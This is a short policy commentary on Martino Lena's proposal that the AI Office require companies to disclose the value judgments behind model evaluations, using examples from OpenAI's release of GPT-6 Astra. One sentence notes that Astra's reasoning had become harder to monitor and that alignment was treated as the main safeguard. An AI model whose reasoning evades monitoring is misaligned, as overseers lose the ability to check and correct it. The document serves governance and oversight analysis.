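Martino Lena argues that companies make many value judgments that look like technical choices. She wants the AI Office to check these judgments, which rerunning tests can't settle. For example, when OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model was able to help but unwilling. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. OpenAI also released Astra although the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

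She proposes that the next version of the Code include a public, regulator-owned taxonomy of the points in a model's life cycle where companies have to make such judgments. Each company would state what it decided at each point and on what principle. The Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could compare them and ask the outliers why they differed.

This would cost far less than the other two proposals, and it could start from public documents, as her examples do. Its weakness is that it again relies on companies to report on themselves. A company that ended a test to meet a launch date could give a better-sounding reason. The training-data summaries are a discouraging precedent, since they also use a common public template and many companies filled it in as vaguely as they could. The taxonomy would also bind only the companies that signed the revised Code, and Meta has not signed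 the current one.

Requiring a company to state in advance what result would stop a release would be most useful if evaluators also had access to the model, because they could then check whether it had reached that result.
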